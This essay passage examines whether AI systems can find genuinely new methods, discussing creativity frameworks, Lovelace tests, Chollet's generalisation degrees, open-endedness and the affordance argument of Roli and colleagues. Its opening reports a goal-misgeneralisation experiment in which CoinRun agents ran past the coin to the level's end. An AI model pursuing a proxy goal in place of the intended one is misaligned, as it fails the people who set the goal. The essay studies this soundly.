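In a 2022 experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a similar mixture in a machine. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a platform video game with automatically generated levels. An agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully jumping over the hazards. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

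This is the same kind of experiment as devaluation. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had called for the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from the agents' scores which goal the behaviour was organised around. Once the coin was moved, the two goals called for different behaviour. By James's criterion the agents did fairly well, since they reached a fixed end past obstacles in new positions, but it was not the end that the reward was meant to teach. The failure became rarer when the researchers also moved the coin in some of the training levels.

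These agents were small networks trained on one game. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of measurement for language models. They measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it is given. They tested each model on the parts of a task separately, estimated how well it should do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. A model that can measure things carefully but stops measuring too early will score badly for goal-directedness, though not for ability.

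Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results don't show how goal-directed the best systems of late 2026 are. The distinction between ability and effort still matters for interpreting later tests, because an agent that doesn't find a second method after its first fails may be unable to find one or may have stopped looking. A model could also be highly goal-directed in this sense while using only one method, if it applied its full ability to that method.

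### Improvising after a change

In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) raise a difficulty with applying animal tests to robots. They define goal-directed behaviour much as the rat researchers do, as behaviour driven by a representation of its expected consequences and by knowledge that the action causes them. This definition does not exclude behaviour that people programmed in advance. A robot that opens a door to leave a building may have that goal because an engineer programmed it in.

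Their other, weaker example is Asimo, a humanoid robot made by Honda, which could kick a football into a goal in a Tokyo museum and would repeat the same movements at the next show. If Asimo was only replaying a script, it would have kept kicking after goals stopped being worth anything, like the rat with a habit. But an engineer could easily add an instruction to stop when the goal no longer counts, and the robot would then pass a devaluation test that its makers had prepared it for.

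Pennartz and colleagues want to know whether a robot can apply what it has learned to new situations and improvise when its surroundings change. They recommend observing it for a long time, while introducing novelties and detours, until observers can rule out ready-made solutions. They compare this with studying Antarctic orcas, which swim together to make waves that wash seals off the ice and have to allow for the positions of the ice, the seal and each other. In 2019 they knew of no robot that came close to passing this test. They are looking for evidence of consciousness, but the test is useful even without that aim because passing it requires behaviour that the robot's makers could not have scripted.

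The kind of change matters. Suppose a woman can get from home to the hospital over a bridge, which takes 7 minutes (4 to the bridge and 3 more to the hospital), or past the station, which takes 11 (5 to the station and then 6). Her route planner adds up the times and picks the bridge. If the bridge closes, the planner removes that road from the map, runs the same calculation and sends her past the station. If she decides to go to the airport instead, it drops the hospital route at once, without having to go there first and find that the trip was pointless. The planner is persistent and plastic, it has as many means as the map has routes, and nobody wrote down the route past the station. But its makers supplied a general procedure for finding detours, so a detour alone cannot rule out a ready-made solution.

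Open-ended adaptivity requires a system to vary its means. A system that did the same thing whatever stood in its way would reach a goal in an unfamiliar activity only by luck, and could never replace a failed method with a new one. But this ability is not enough. The planner has it, yet can only find paths made up of roads on its map. If a flood covers all the roads, it will report that there is no route. The woman might borrow a neighbour's boat, or remember that what she needs is treatment and get a doctor to talk her through it by phone. Adding roads to the map would not help the planner find either solution.

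## What makes a path new in kind

Borrowing a boat or phoning a doctor looks like a new kind of path to treatment, while a detour past the station looks like more of the same. It is hard to say why, because whether a path counts as new depends on how much detail we use to describe it. Every path is new if we describe it in enough detail, since no two walks to the hospital put the feet in exactly the same places. But hardly any path is new if the description is general enough. The boat is one more way of moving from here to there, and the guest with the sieve passed hot water through ground coffee and held back the grounds, as every filter machine does.

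Counting the possible paths doesn't settle whether one is new in kind. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten basic actions, such as grasping, turning and pouring, and a job takes twelve of them. That allows a trillion different sequences. The robot can have rehearsed only a tiny fraction of these, so nearly anything it does could count as new. But one could also argue that none of it is new, because every sequence consists of the same ten actions. The same is true of the books people write, which all use the same few dozen letters and punctuation marks.

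Whether an AI system has found a new kind of path or only recombined what it already had depends on how finely the path is described, so a critic and an enthusiast can each always be right by choosing the level of description that suits them. For their disagreement to be about the system and not just the choice of description, they have to agree on a level before they see what the system does, and they need a reason for choosing it.

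### Boden's three kinds

The philosopher Margaret Boden compared new ideas with the range of ideas that were already available. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi summarise her three forms of creativity in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way.
- Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is the system of rules and assumptions that generates the possibilities in a domain.
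- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts that were inconceivable before.

The route planner's space contains every route along the roads on its map, so any detour it finds is exploratory, however long or surprising. The boat and the phone call are both outside that space. The phone call also drops the assumption that the woman has to travel at all.

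This suggests that a path is new in kind if it lies outside the space a system was already searching. Whether it does depends on how we define that space. If the planner's makers had included waterways, the boat trip would be one more route on the map. For the woman, who has known about boats since childhood, the trip combines familiar ideas. The same trip can therefore belong to any of Boden's three kinds, depending on whose ideas we compare it with. To judge what an AI system can find, we should compare the path with the system's own repertoire when it meets the situation.

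Franceschelli and Musolesi often use a more demanding standard, comparing against everything people have thought of so far. They hold that agents built on language models already manage combinational and exploratory creativity but cannot approach transformational creativity. An agent chooses each action by predicting likely text, so in their view it stays within the system of ideas it learned from people. The same argument would also apply to agents that write their own tools, because a language model writes those tools too.

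The argument is weaker than it looks. A model that samples from probabilities can produce sequences no person has written, and those probabilities change with the situation the prompt describes. Sampling alone doesn't determine how far the result can be from the training examples. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for further training that pushes a model away from the human pattern. Reinforcement learning can do this, since it can reward success however the model achieves it. Whether it has led models to new kinds of path is a question for experiments.

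They also say that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. One method is to train a system on examples that vary in *n* dimensions and test it on cases with one more dimension, like training it on flat shapes and testing it on solid ones. But someone has to invent each test, which itself takes transformational creativity. They expect that people will recognise it only when an agent does something like starting a new artistic style or deriving a new non-Euclidean geometry. The guest with the sieve and almost everyone else would fail that standard, so it is a poor test of an ability that people supposedly have and machines lack.

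### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, looked at what a machine's makers can explain. They thought that attempts to pass Turing's conversation test had turned into attempts to trick the judges. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (2001), sets out the conditions of their alternative. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes if and only if:

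1. A produces an output *o*.
2. The output comes from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. H cannot use A's design, its stored knowledge and its main functions to explain where *o* came from. Nor can anyone else who knows as much as H and has the same resources.

The makers know how the program works, can freeze it and inspect its parts, and can take months, or even a year or two, to explain its output. Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a theorem-proving program, solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. It would still fail the test, because anyone who knew its axioms, search procedure and rules of inference could explain the proof perfectly. BRUTUS, a story-writing program he built with Ferrucci, also fails. It can write "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns", but only because Ferrucci wrote a grammar for bizarre comparisons and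 supplied suitable words, such as "bleeding".

BRUTUS's failure is more damaging than OTTER's. BRUTUS's programmers supplied the kind of sentence it writes. OTTER's programmers supplied rules of inference, but nobody had the proof until the program found it. A path can be new even if it can be explained. If a mathematician had found the same proof, she would have discovered something new, even if she could explain afterwards exactly how she got there.

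Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that the original Lovelace Test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. For a learning system, they could work out what data had led to the output.

Large neural networks raise the opposite objection, that a system can pass the test because its makers don't understand it. Suppose two companies train identical networks, but only one company has tools for analysing weights that are good enough to explain how the network solves a problem. That company's network fails the test, and the other company's passes. A defender could reply that the test assumes a maker with every possible tool, but then the result depends on what counts as an explanation. If tracing the arithmetic through the weights is enough, every network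 fails. If the maker has to say in plain terms why the network gave this output and not another, a network with random weights might pass by repeating the same gibberish. The three conditions don't require the output to be good, although Bringsjord introduces the test with the example of a stunning story.

Riedl's own test does not depend on explanations. A human evaluator asks for a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints on it, while a referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. His example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. Each evaluator adds one constraint per round until the agent fails, and the agent's score is the average of the rounds in which it fails. If it fails in rounds 5, 8 and 11 with three evaluators, it scores 8. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator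 could pass, but language models now write stories like his example on request.

An evaluator could apply the constraints to paths by ruling out known methods one at a time, asking for coffee without a coffee maker, then without a sieve, then without a stove. An agent that kept succeeding could not be using any of the banned methods, but it might be using one that the evaluator forgot to ban.

### New to the system, or to its makers as well

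Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asked how far a system can go beyond the situations it has met before. He distinguished several degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in pictures it has not seen |
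| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | Making coffee in a random kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People, and possibly other intelligent species |

At the time, he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

He also distinguished two kinds of generalisation by who had met the situation before. In system-centric generalisation, a system handles situations it has not encountered. In developer-aware generalisation, the situations are new to its developers as well. Suppose a delivery robot that has worked only in summer meets snow and takes shorter steps because an engineer wrote a routine for snow. The robot has generalised only in the system-centric sense, because the engineer knew about snow and had already decided what the robot should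 do.

This distinction affects what counts as "not set by its programming". The snow was new to the robot, but the program set the response. Success in a situation that is new only to the system is weak evidence that the system found its own path, because its makers may have found the path for it. Chollet points out that the two kinds of generalisation become the same if we count the developers as part of the system, which is roughly how Samuel thought of his checkers program. People generalise in both senses, adapting quickly to situations they have never met, including many that no human met while the species was evolving.

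A test of an AI system can be worthless if it ignores what the developers knew about the problems. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A person who takes such a test has to work out the answers, but a programmer who knows what the puzzles are like can write a general solution into the code. Chollet argues that the developers, not the AI, are then solving the problems. He also holds that testing an agent on unseen levels of CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, measures only local generalisation, because the levels are new samples of the same task.

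With language models, the people who wrote the training text matter as well as the developers. But even if a situation is new to all of them, the path may not be. A burglar who tries every number from 000 upwards on an unfamiliar combination lock is using a very old method. AlphaGo, by contrast, found unfamiliar moves in a game it had practised extensively. Chollet's distinctions therefore help to decide whether an activity is unfamiliar, but they don't settle whether a path is new in kind.

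### Novelty that an observer can learn from

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define novelty by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be designs, strategies or paths. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*. The size of her error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is its average over chance. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

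- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* for which E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much she has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for every *T*, and whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. The more she has seen, the better she predicts any given later artefact.

Suppose a machine designs gadgets. The first has one part, and each later gadget keeps all the earlier parts and adds one that nobody could have guessed. An engineer who has studied the first *t* gadgets can predict the parts she has seen, but she misses the *T* − *t* parts that the machine has added since. Her error is the number of parts she misses:

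| Gadgets studied | Error on gadget 4 | Error on gadget 5 | Error on gadget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, so the gadgets are novel to her, and fall down each column, so she is learning. If the machine never stops, it is open-ended for her.

Random noise does not meet the definition. If the engineer guesses the flips of a fair coin, she will be wrong half the time, whichever flip she is predicting and however many she has watched, so every number in the table would be 0.5. Single flips can still surprise her, but her average error does not grow.

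Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows only random noise. A viewer may get better at predicting the noise until she knows what it is like in general, after which she finds nothing new in it. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each kind may be novel, but watching the earlier ones doesn't help her predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count the ability to exclude noise as an advantage of their definition over the one in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023), which is based on endless novelty alone.

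Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. A mouse recognises none of the gadget's parts, so it misses all six parts of gadget 6, no matter how many gadgets it has seen. Its errors increase along the rows but never decrease down the columns. A superintelligent alien that already knows every part makes no errors, so nothing is novel to it. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and an alien looking at aircraft designs.

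They don't think this makes the definition useless. Once we have chosen an observer and, without knowing anything about the system, a way to measure her errors, we can find out by experiment whether the system is open-ended for her. They give priority to human observers. Patent law has a similar test, which is whether an invention would be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

The definition is very strict in requiring the observer's errors to fall with every artefact she sees. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the errors only have to be unlikely to rise. They also allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. They put the limit for AdA, the agent trained on simulated tasks, at about a month of training, after which novelty starts to level off.

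In other ways it is too loose for the claim about AI. It doesn't mention a goal, so the gadgets needn't be useful. The gadget machine also satisfies both formulas just by adding one more part each time. Few people would call the result a new kind of design, even if it is hard to predict.

Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, were not open-ended for anyone who could model their training data, because such an observer eventually finds nothing new in a fixed set of data. But they added that a model's output depends on its context, so the model could in principle keep recombining concepts in an open-ended way if something outside it checked the results. An agent that can run its own code and read the error messages has a check of this kind, at least for programming.

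### An index of adaptivity

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, proposes to measure how little help a system needs from people. Developers have to choose many settings, called hyperparameters, before a learning system will work well. The step size *η* in the training formula is one of them. Kriuk's adaptivity index is

α = (1 − *h* / *h*ₘₐₓ) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the average number of settings that people have to tune per task in the system being scored. A specialised system that people have tuned by hand for the task needs *h*ₘₐₓ settings, and *ρ* is the scored system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and a more general system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the general system scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.855.

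The index is useful because it draws attention to human help that may not show up in test scores. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt template as tuning, so a language model that succeeds only after someone rewords its instructions for each task would score lower. Anyone who claims an agent found its own path should report this kind of help.

A high score on Kriuk's index may show that nobody helped the system, but it cannot show that the path was new. Kriuk calls the index "intentionally crude" and admits that developers could game this kind of count by turning adjustable settings into constants that they still choose themselves. The index also gives a trivial setting the same weight as one that determines the whole result. A system can even get a perfect score without adapting. Chollet's example of a system with no generalisation is a noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible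 game. It needs no tuning and plays perfectly, so it would score 1 against a specialist that needed tuning. Kriuk's full definition would exclude the program because it also requires a system to reconfigure itself for each task, but the formula omits this requirement. The monograph is also about how learning systems adapt, and it expressly sets aside how agents adapt their behaviour.

### A robot with a broken leg

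A six-legged robot built by Antoine Cully and colleagues is hard to judge by any of these criteria. It adapts to damage, but it does so by choosing from gaits, or ways of walking, that an algorithm prepared beforehand. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), an early version of a paper published in 2015, describes how the algorithm used a simulation of the robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a prediction of how well it would work. The robot initially assigns low confidence to these predictions because it has not tried the gaits in reality.

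If the robot senses that it is performing worse, perhaps because a leg has broken, it selects the most promising gait, tries it and measures the result. It uses the result to update its predictions and its confidence in them, then chooses again. It stops when a gait's measured performance exceeds 90% of the highest prediction on the map. Suppose the first gait has a predicted speed of 0.40 metres per second but reaches only 0.10. The robot lowers its predictions and tries another, which reaches 0.30. If the highest prediction on the map is now 0.32, the robot stops, because 0.30 is more than 90% of 0.32, which is 0.288. With this method, the robot found a working gait within minutes of being damaged.

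The criteria give very different verdicts:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boden's three kinds | Exploratory | The robot searches a fixed space of gaits |
| Lovelace test | Fails | Its makers can explain the choice from the map, the trials and the rule for updating |
| Lovelace 2.0 test | Could pass, but only for walking | An evaluator could choose the damage but could not ask for anything except a gait |
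| Degrees of generalisation | More than local, less than broad | Its makers planned for damage without planning for each injury, but the task is still walking |
| Novelty and learnability | Not open-ended | The map is finite, and anyone who has studied it knows all the gaits |
| Adaptivity index | High | Nobody has to retune the robot after an injury |

If the injured robot walked 80% as fast as one that engineers had retuned by hand for the same injury, it would score 0.8 on the adaptivity index. That high score reflects a real ability to adapt, because nobody told the robot how to walk with that leg broken, and nobody designed the 13,000 gaits one by one, the way Ferrucci designed BRUTUS's comparisons.

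The robot still falls well short of open-ended adaptivity. The algorithm had found the gait in simulation before the leg broke, and afterwards the robot only found which of its existing gaits would work. The gait was therefore not new in kind, and walking was already a familiar activity. The map is also a list drawn up in advance, which the condition of no fixed limit excludes. If none of the 13,000 gaits works, the robot has nothing else to try, whereas a hiker with a broken leg might crawl, use a branch as a crutch or shout for help.

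A bigger map would not change this, and neither would letting the robot compute new gaits after the injury. It would then be using paths it had never rehearsed, but they would still be gaits, which differ from one another only in how the legs move. Since a path can be unrehearsed without being new in kind, an experimenter has to check whether it is both. Before running the test, she should write down what is already in the system's repertoire and what would count as a different method, because once she has seen the result, she can make almost any path look old or new.

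### Should the product or the process count?

All this assumes that we can judge a path by comparing it with others. Franceschelli and Musolesi call an approach functionalist if it judges creativity by observable results. A product has to be new, surprising and valuable, but it doesn't matter what produced it. On this approach even nature is creative, since people find its shells and leaves new, surprising and valuable. The approach can apply to single steps as well as the final result. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots and still serve an ordinary stew, and ordinary steps may lead to something original.

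Their ontological approach looks at the process, who carries it out and the surrounding society. They argue that current agents lack motivation of their own, learning that lasts beyond the episode, and intentions and a personality. They attribute all these gaps to a lack of consciousness. In their view, an agent without consciousness may be able to do something creative, but it cannot be creative in the full sense.

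Chollet cares about the process for a different reason. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. Chollet thinks people who accuse critics of changing the standard for intelligence each time a machine masters something are confusing intelligence with the things that intelligent people make.

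A functionalist test alone can't settle whether an AI system can find new kinds of path, because a memorised recipe and an invented one can produce the same cup of coffee. We also need to know where the method came from, including what the program contained, what the training covered and how much people helped. We can answer these questions about the process without deciding whether the system is conscious.

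The other parts of the ontological approach matter less here. A guest who makes coffee because her host asks for it is just as inventive as one who wants it herself. Consciousness may affect whether an agent deserves credit for a discovery, but that is a separate question from which paths machines can find. The case for requiring lasting learning is stronger, because an agent that forgets each new method will find it hard to build on its discoveries. But a guest who forgot by morning how she made the coffee would still have found a way to make it.

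## The argument that no algorithm can find new uses for things

The guest in the strange kitchen used a sieve and kitchen paper in a way that nobody had shown her. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm could do this, on any computer or in any robot. If they are right, any new use that an AI system seems to find must have come from its makers or its training data, so we needn't investigate whether the system found it by itself.

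Roli and colleagues' argument is about affordances, which are the things an object or situation allows a given agent to do. People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but a person can also use one to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know them all in advance, but they don't claim that it is infinite.

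They add that one use does not follow from another. An engine block belongs in a car, but someone could also build a tractor on it, store wine bottles in its cylinders, hold down papers with it or crack coconuts on its corners. A person who knows only that it can hold down papers cannot deduce that it can crack coconuts, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard corners.

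We can set out the argument like this:

1. To reach its goals in the real world, an agent has to find new affordances.
2. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works only within a space of objects, properties and relations that someone has defined beforehand, and it can find only what follows from those definitions.
4. So no algorithm can find a new affordance.
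5. Organisms do find new affordances.
6. So organisms can do something that no algorithm can, and no algorithm will ever have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues define an algorithm as anything that could run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any program. Their definition includes neural networks.

The claim that agents need new affordances is easy to accept, at least for unfamiliar activities and if "new" means new to the agent. So is the claim that organisms find them. Roli and colleagues mention the New Caledonian crow, which can solve multi-step problems with improvised tools. The disagreement is about the lists and the predefined space.

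### Finding things that nobody can list

The fact that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver doesn't show that a program can't find another one. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *What is consciousness?*, ask whether the number of uses is exactly 16 or infinite. It plainly isn't 16, and nobody could establish that it is infinite. Similarly, programs kept finding larger twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) while nobody knew whether the pairs ever ran out.

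Kauffman and Roli think that the uses of things do not form sets, and that we therefore cannot apply numbers, equations or logic to them. Their reason is that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members, and we cannot prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. But the rule about identical sets doesn't require anyone to be able to prove that the sets are identical.

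They could answer that a program can check whether two numbers are twin primes, while there is no formula for checking whether something is a use. That is a real difference, but a robot can find out whether an engine block cracks coconuts without a formula, by hitting one against the other and seeing what happens.

*Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016) also discusses productive sets, which make mathematically precise the idea that no program can list everything of a certain kind. If a program lists only members of a productive set, it always misses at least one. The true statements of arithmetic are an example. Yet the definition requires a computable method that takes any such program and produces a member it missed. So even where no program can list everything, a program can always add something new to a given list. Nobody has shown that the uses of a screwdriver are as hard to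 list as the truths of arithmetic, but even if they were, that would not stop programs from finding new ones.

A trivial program can write down every use that anyone could describe. It prints all the strings made of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. One of them is "crack coconuts on its corners". That phrase has 29 characters, and there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ strings of that length, so at a billion strings a second the program would take around 10²⁵ years to get through them. The program also doesn't sort the good uses from the rest. The difficulty is therefore in picking out the few promising uses, which is the focus of Jaeger's later work.

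### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger distinguishes small worlds from large ones, a contrast he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, everything is explicit and well-defined. Noughts and crosses is a small world, with nine squares, two marks and a rule for winning. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. For example, a cook who smells burning has to work out whether the smell comes from the oven, the toaster or a neighbour's kitchen, and whether it matters.

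According to Jaeger, organisms live in a large world and algorithms live in a small one, no matter how much training data they have. A person can stop seeing an engine block as part of a car and see it as something heavy with corners. Jaeger holds that an algorithm cannot switch frames like this because it has only one frame, made up of its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop this into an argument about relevance. They accept that people and animals handle hard problems with rules of thumb, which save them from considering every possibility. But they argue that an agent must recognise what kind of problem it faces before it can choose a suitable rule, and to recognise it, the agent must pick out the features that matter. If it searches for those features, it needs to know where to search,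 which raises the same problem again, without end. A general definition of relevance would stop the regress, but they think there can't be one, because the things relevant in different situations have no property in common. They conclude that organisms must settle what is relevant by a process that is not wholly algorithmic.

The regress is a serious problem for any program or organism that has to look up a rule before it does anything. Real organisms avoid it because their bodies and histories make some things stand out without a search. A trained neural network can avoid it in a similar way. Its weights make some parts of the input affect the output more than others, and the network doesn't consult a rule about which parts to consider. Like an organism, it may still respond to the wrong things.

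Jaeger and colleagues would reply that people still supplied the frame, because they chose the training data and the objective, even where the learning method leaves a lot open. They also hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that has no goals of its own. Lacking its own goals might affect whether the system cares about the outcome, but it matters less for whether the system can tell what would help. A caterer can tell what is relevant to feeding eighty guests even though the client chose the menu.

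Jaeger and colleagues' own account of how organisms find new uses for things describes a process that a program could, it seems, at least partly copy. An organism keeps adjusting the balance between competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting what it already knows, according to how well it is doing. They compare this to natural selection, but deny that it is an algorithm because the organism's goals, possible actions and affordances keep changing one another. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the same theory of relevance into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. Even if a program built on those principles worked very well, it would not refute Jaeger and colleagues, because they accept that algorithms can mimic the process and claim only that no algorithm can capture it completely.

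### What counts as a predefined space

Roli and colleagues compare the possibilities open to a program to what a child can build with LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together only in certain ways, so although she can build an enormous number of things, the possibilities are fixed in advance. If she also has sticky tape and a cutter, she can join the bricks in ways their makers never provided for and cut them into any shape, so nobody could define the possibilities beforehand.

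This describes some programs well. A traditional planning program has a list of objects, their properties and the effects of each action. Roli and colleagues grant that it could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if its makers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that hitting breakable things against hard, sharp corners breaks them. But its makers would then have worked out most of the solution themselves. If they had left out the corners, the program could not have discovered them through more reasoning.

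A system that takes in pictures can find features that nobody told it to look for. Roli and colleagues describe a riddle in which the solver has to ignore the digits' values and count the closed loops in their shapes. By that rule, 8809 gives 6, because each 8 has two loops and the 0 and the 9 have one each. A program that receives only the number 8,809, and knows nothing about how people write it, cannot find the loops, but a program that receives a photograph of the page can find them without being told that loops might matter.

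A predefined input format doesn't limit what the input can reveal to a predefined list. The photograph's format does fix every possible photograph in advance. If the photograph has a million pixels, each with 256 levels of red, green and blue, the number of possible photographs has more than seven million digits. These include a recognisable picture of every object that anyone could put in front of the camera. A human eye also sends signals to the brain along a limited number of nerve fibres, and nobody thinks this stops people from seeing new uses for things.

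Roli and colleagues consider a similar objection, that deep learning can find patterns nobody specified. They reply that the space is still "implicitly given" by the algorithm and the way people train it, because a network can detect correlations only between variables someone has defined, and its designers choose how to score it. Jaeger adds that the correlations were already in the data, even if no human could have detected them.

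The word "implicitly" weakens this reply. The premise makes a testable prediction about a planner, which will never use corners if it lacks the fact about them. With a network, it is hard to say what the premise rules out. If a robot with a camera cracked a coconut on an engine block, Roli and colleagues could say that the possibility was implicit in its pixels and its training. Read that broadly, the premise rules out as little as Samuel's slogan about the checkers program.

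Roli and colleagues hold that all algorithms operate deductively, so they can only draw out what their premises contain. But a program can also receive new information while it runs. A textbook Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, runs and returns an answer. *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* points out that a program that takes in new input while it runs is, strictly speaking, not a Turing machine of this kind. The computer scientist Peter Wegner went further, arguing that "interaction is more powerful than algorithms", a view that *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) takes up with approval.

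The argument has a problem even if we don't accept Wegner's slogan. If someone recorded everything a robot's sensors picked up in an afternoon, an ordinary program could take the recording as input and produce the same responses. But the recording would contain facts about engine blocks that were not in any program. The robot may process its observations deductively, but it gets the observations themselves from its sensors. The learning agent in the grid also learned where the wall was by bumping into it.

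### A robot, an engine block and a coconut

Roli and colleagues anticipated that people would bring up robots and gave a more detailed argument about them. In their example, a robot's goal is to open a coconut, and it has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way of knowing that these properties matter and that having moved the block to the left does not. Kauffman and Roli describe one solution in which the robot turns the block by 40 degrees, tips it to an angle of 24 degrees, picks up the coconut and drives it against a corner of the block, stopping before it destroys the coconut. None of the early steps brings the robot any visible benefit, so it cannot tell that it is getting closer.

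Suppose a solution takes five steps, each with 100 options, and each attempt lasts ten seconds. If the robot learned only at the end whether it had succeeded, it would need ten billion attempts on average, which would take more than 3,000 years. If it could tell after each step whether that step was right, it would need about 500 attempts and finish in under an hour and a half.

This is a strong argument against blind search. But a robot can also do better by ruling out unpromising options before it starts. If it knows enough about hard things, brittle things and coconuts to narrow each step down to five options, there are only 3,125 sequences, and it can try them all in less than nine hours without any feedback. People also start with this kind of knowledge, which they gain as children by dropping things and banging them together. The robot may have got its knowledge from people, but the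 guest who knew about sieves also learned about them from other people.

The 2022 paper says that robots cannot find and exploit new affordances. A year later, Kauffman and Roli wrote that a robot "can rarely" find a series of them, and only over a much longer time than it has for the task. This much weaker claim makes the question one of speed, which depends on what the robot already knows and how well it searches.

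Kauffman and Roli make a similar concession about evolution. *The Hiatus Between Organism and Machine Evolution* (Roli and Kauffman, 2022) describes how communities of microbes seize new affordances through inherited variation. Kauffman and Roli also give the example of the swim bladder, which evolved from the lungs of lungfish. They say that even if organisms had no minds, evolution would still find new affordances, slowly, by stumbling on them. But engineers can write variation and selection into a program. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin asks why only a long process of trial and error should be able to make minds, when engineers can use the same techniques and add rational design. He names Kauffman and Roli's work as one of the thoughtful examples of the view he is criticising.

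Evidence from simulated evolution supports Roli and colleagues' claim about small worlds. In Avida, a well-known simulation, digital organisms compete for resources and can become parasites or predators. But they can use a "new" food source only because the programmers defined it as food, as they defined everything else in Avida. Such simulations also tend to get stuck at some level of complexity.

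An experiment with real hardware came out differently. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits. The algorithm varied the connections between real transistors and kept the circuits that came closest to producing a steady oscillating signal. Some of the successful circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating their own oscillations. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, although the algorithm had been given no information about radio waves or aerials.

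The radio looks like a new use for a circuit board, found by an algorithm, outside the categories the board's makers had in mind. The algorithm could find it because it was working with real transistors, not a description of them. Roli and colleagues could reply that the algorithm stumbled on the radio without understanding it, and that the experimenters chose the goal. Both points are true, but they argued that algorithms cannot find new affordances at all, and by their own account organisms have found plenty by stumbling on them.

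### Would the argument rule out organisms too?

An organism consists of atoms that obey the laws of physics. If a computer could simulate those atoms closely enough, a simulated guest would reach for a simulated sieve, and an algorithm would have found a new use for it. The simulation would only have to behave like some possible guest, not match a particular one. So anyone who thinks that organisms can find new uses for things but algorithms can't has to say either that no computer could simulate the relevant physics or that the simulation wouldn't count as finding a new use.

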